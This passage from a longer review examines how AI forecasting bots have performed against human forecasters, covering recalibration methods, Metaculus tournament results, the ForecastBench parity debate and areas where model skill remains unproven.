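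- The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and raised its score from 38.6 to 45.8, on a logarithmic scale where 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. On yes-or-no questions, that is like raising the probability given to the correct answer from 65% to 69%. The trained model matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro.
- OpenForecaster, from the Max Planck Society, also brought a small open model close to older commercial ones.

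These figures come from backtests, so they may overstate the models' accuracy. Foresight-32B has also ranked first on a live leaderboard for sports forecasts. None of the three projects needed the human examples that Sempere wanted to collect, probably because settled questions are easier to find than careful written forecasts. Halawi and colleagues alone gathered 48,754 questions. Still, fine-tuning remained rare among competitors for some time. When Metaculus surveyed thirteen bots with above-average scores in late 2024, only one used it.

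### Averaging and recalibrating

Two runs of the same system on the same question can find different articles and reach different probabilities. Averaging those probabilities gives a better Brier score, where lower is better, than the runs get on average. Suppose one run gives 40%, another gives 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20, while their average forecast, 60%, scores 0.16. The difference of 0.04 is exactly the variance of the two forecasts (the average squared distance from their mean), and this holds whatever the outcome.

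For the AIA system, averaging ten runs lowered the score by about 0.004, which implies that a run typically differed from the average by six or seven percentage points. Most of the benefit came from the first five runs. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, the median forecast of the best two to ten bots was more accurate than the best bot alone, but adding weaker bots made the median less accurate.

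Recalibration corrects a consistent bias in the probabilities. Alur and colleagues found that models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. They attribute this to the models' later training on human judgements. To correct it, they use a version of Platt scaling that raises the odds, p/(1 − p), to a fixed power, here √3 (about 1.73), and converts the result back to a probability. A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5, which become 2.02, or 67%. A forecast of 80% becomes 92%, and 50% stays the same.

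This one-line formula lowered the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, an improvement four times as large as the supervisor's. Metaculus found a larger improvement, 0.016, when it recalibrated bots' yes-or-no forecasts from the first half of 2025.

The formula makes a forecast worse if it is on the wrong side of 50% or already extreme enough. If the event happens after a forecast of 40%, the formula lowers the forecast to 33% and raises its Brier score from 0.36 to 0.45. Halawi and colleagues' system was already well calibrated, and the standard corrections they tried didn't improve it. In spring 2026, bots that pushed their forecasts towards 0% or 100% tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.30, though this could be chance. The token probabilities that Dai and colleagues measured were too extreme, so they would need a power below 1. One therefore has to check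 a model's past forecasts before choosing a correction.

### Did tweaking begin to pay?

Sempere stopped because he thought that GPT-3 was at an early stage where tweaking brought little benefit, and that this might change. That stage lasted at least two more years. In Metaculus's first four tournaments, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, the choice of model mattered more than anything else its analysts examined. Bots that ran a leading model with a single prompt regularly placed in the top five, and one using OpenAI's o1 won in early 2025.

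By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey were using a leading model, and scaffolds began to make a difference to bots' scores. The top five bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 peer-score points a question. New models were adding about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold equals around nine months of model progress, though the range implies anything from six months to a year. All of these bots ran GPT-5, so a better model doesn't explain the gap. Luck may explain some of it, because the five were the most successful of more than a hundred entries.

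Metaculus's plain bots have also fallen in the rankings. The best of them came second of 96 in mid-2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Better scaffolds probably explain part of the drop, but newer models may have contributed too. The best plain bot in spring ran GPT-5.1, while leading competitors reported using GPT-5.2 or later.

The surveys offer weaker evidence, because they only show which habits go with high scores. A team with more money can buy more searches and better models, so every expensive habit will seem to work. Prize winners also had to answer the survey, while for others it was optional. Setting a minimum and maximum probability had the strongest correlation with success among the autumn winners, at 0.48, but in spring the correlation was −0.03. None of the 33 features that Metaculus tested in spring was statistically significant after correcting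 for the number of tests.

If tweaking now helps more, as Sempere predicted, the hours people spend on their bots should correlate more strongly with their scores. That correlation was 0.08 in autumn and 0.32 in spring, which fits his prediction but could still be chance. In *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), the company FutureSearch similarly says that most of the work behind its rankings was repeated testing on questions that had already settled. Its bot was first of 163 in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament at the time of writing.

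## How language models have scored against human forecasters since

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

Nine months before Sempere's post, *Getting GPT-3 to predict Metaculus questions* tested GPT-3 on all the yes-or-no questions that had settled clearly on Metaculus by May 2022, nearly 800 in total. The prompt introduced a knowledgeable and modest analyst, listed three events with likelihoods of 43%, 64% and 55%, and left a blank for the likelihood of a fourth. This resembles Sempere's second method without the worked reasoning. GPT-3 gave a usable number for 770 questions. Its Brier score (mean squared error) was 0.33, compared with 0.19 for the human crowd.

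GPT-3 scored worse than the 0.25 for a constant 50% and no better than random guessing, even though many of the questions had settled before OpenAI trained it, so leakage should have helped. The post's author suspected that GPT-3 couldn't turn its information into numbers. It might have the information that the sun won't explode tomorrow without connecting this to a figure near 0%. The prompt may also have contributed, since its three examples were all fairly close to 50% and the author chose it mainly because it produced usable numbers most often. The author didn't try Sempere's first method, which doesn't require the model to write a percentage.

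GPT-4 did better a year later, but not by enough to show that it had any skill. In *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, Schoenegger and Park (2023) entered it in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and attracted 843 participants. They used the 23 yes-or-no questions, none of which had an answer yet. They prompted GPT-4 to act as a superforecaster and consider base rates, and gave it Metaculus's background notes and, where one was already visible, the crowd's median forecast. GPT-4 answered each question once, and they compared its answer with the crowd's median at the end of the same day.

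GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the crowd 0.07. The crowd's lead was statistically significant, but the difference between GPT-4 and a constant 50% forecast was not (p = 0.23). With only 23 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest amount of skill. Given the spread of its scores, GPT-4's long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.28. GPT-4's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 16 questions, and the crowd's for 22.

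In 2024, Halawi and colleagues' system had a Brier score within 0.03 of the human crowd's, while Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters still outperformed the best models. In 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions and concluded that the best might be as good as the average person on a forecasting site. It also found that forecasts were less accurate when requested as part of a fictional story, even with the same news articles in the prompt.

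### Bots against the Metaculus Pros

Metaculus has compared bots with its Pros, a group it selects for their forecasting records, since mid-2024. Both sides answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round, in which ten Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots and combined their forecasts into a team forecast, normally the median. Choosing the team on separate questions matters because the best ten of 173 bots on any set of questions will include some that were merely lucky.

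The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last hour and a half of that period, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from them.

The bot team's head-to-head score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to what actually happened. A score of zero is a tie. If the bots give yes a 70% chance and the Pros give it 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13, when the answer is yes. When the answer is no, b and p are 30% and 20%, and the bots score about +41.

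| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6 to 6 (estimated from the p-value) |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, such as 66% instead of 80%. At −0.26, the difference is about a quarter of one percent. The Pros were still ahead in summer, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935, so a gap at least that large would nearly always appear by chance between equal teams. The interval is wide enough to include a real lead of several points for either side. The series establishes that the bots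 improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026, but the change from spring to summer is too small to count as further progress.

In a summer ranking of individuals, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. As in spring, adding weaker bots made the combined forecast worse. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

### The Metaculus Cup

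Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 or 60 questions. Booth (2025) reported in *British AI beats human experts in contest to predict future* that Mantic's bot came eighth in summer 2025. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, while the summer contest was still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

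De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, likens these results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen. A year earlier he argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. One reason is that an agent can do so much research. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

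The Cup is weaker evidence than the match against the Pros because luck plays a large part over fifty questions and many entrants answer only a few. *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's synthesis of its own analyses, reports that one of the company's plain bots finished the spring Cup 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. The bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) nevertheless cites a September report on the Cup in *The Economist* as evidence that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters.

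### ForecastBench and the argument over parity

ForecastBench is the other main source for that claim. Half of its questions are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices. The rest are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The benchmark converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score B to an index of 100 × (1 − √B). A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

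In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced that several AI systems had likely reached parity with superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the leading system, Cassi's, and values between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The data therefore don't show a difference in accuracy, but they don't rule one out. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The Institute considers these a better test of human-like skill than dataset questions because they often involve one-off events, while dataset questions favor systems that can look up many figures.

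Harford wrote in October that the superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI scored 68.8. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts all date from July 2024, and the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated them. Superforecasters normally work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. The July finding therefore concerns a limited version of superforecasting. The Institute also warns that its statistical method for linking the 2024 forecasts to the present is becoming less reliable.

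Good Judgment also questions whether the models are forecasting at all. For market questions, the benchmark includes the current market price in the prompt, so a model could get a respectable score by repeating it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Some of Good Judgment's other evidence is weaker. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. It says superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by holding at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. But moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by just 0.0064, and someone who habitually rounds up to 100% would look equally skilled until an expected event didn't happen. Good Judgment also cites the Pros' large lead over bots at Metaculus, but Wilson's spring analysis, published less than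 six weeks later, put that lead at only 1.25 points.

### Can anyone beat the price?

In August 2026, Dominus took up the question about copying in an EA Forum post, *The Copier Line*. Sempere's site hosts a mirror of the forum, but he didn't write the analysis. For market questions, ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had settled, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on its own, later questions. The benchmark compares these margins because the superforecasters and Cassi's system never answered the same questions.

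Of the 527 entries with enough settled market questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

Dominus describes this as losing to the price in the prompt, but the calculation uses a later price. The prompts contained a price from ten days before the forecasts were due, while the benchmark scores entries against the price on the due date. The older price is less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 compared with 0.0767 for the later one. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore tend to lose to the later price, and some of the 442 may have done little more than that. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than the older price.

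Copying the latest market price would only tie with the market, so copying alone can't explain a real lead over it. It is unclear whether Cassi's system has a real lead. Without the correction for multiple tests, its p-value is 0.004, and the superforecasters' is 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. But the Institute singled out Cassi's system because it had the best results on the leaderboard, and those results could have been partly due to chance.

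The superforecasters had the market prices too. One wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. So both sides were partly adjusting an existing forecast, which is a different task from the one Sempere gave GPT-3.

In the same analysis, the comparison closest to Sempere's set-up uses ForecastBench's own baseline models, which lack the tools and scaffolds of the competing systems. ForecastBench runs them on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, they scored 51.5 on the index (a Brier score of about 0.235), barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1 (about 0.102), still below the 70.9 (about 0.085) they would have scored by repeating the price.

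The figure of 51.5 is a median over runs of models from different dates, so a current model might do considerably better. The questions are also hard for a model that hasn't seen the news. About half had a market price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so people following events thought them nearly settled, but a model without the news would often have to guess.

The index changes over time. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because harder questions had been added to the pool, although their forecasts and the outcomes had hardly changed. Human and model scores are therefore comparable only when they are from the same date.

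New human forecasts would settle more of this argument than further adjustments to the old ones. The Forecasting Research Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in October Harford wrote that the benchmark was still gathering more human forecasts. Good Judgment would prefer an ongoing contest in which both sides can update their forecasts and decision-makers propose the questions.

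### Where skill is less established

Most of these results concern events no more than a few months away. The questions in Metaculus's spring round, for instance, all settled between January and May 2026. Sempere's question about Putin had almost eleven months to run. The tournaments provide little evidence about forecasts over several years.

Another gap is in conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the opposition wins an election. They are useful for decisions but hard to score, because if the opposition loses, nobody learns whether the forecast was good. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to in November thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these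 questions and expected it to improve gradually. The Institute is working on a new test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what effect an event would have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance of a recession before an election. The opposition wins 80% of the time in a recession and 50% of the time otherwise. Whoever wins, the economy is weak the following year in 70% of cases after a recession and 20% without one. The correct conditional forecasts of a weak economy are then 46% if the opposition wins and 31% if it loses. The election result has no effect on the economy, and the forecasts differ only because a recession makes both an opposition win and a weak economy more likely.

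The Institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test whether models can separate cause from coincidence. They can reload a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to measure that decision's true effect, which is impossible with a real event such as an election. The approach assumes that skill at causal questions in a game carries over at least partly to the real world.

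AI progress is a third weak spot, for both human and AI forecasters. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, at only 5% for the year. He counts this among the forecasts that underestimated AI. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor calibration, but he also links to a long list of other misses and says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts he consulted don't think there is a special problem with forecasting AI.
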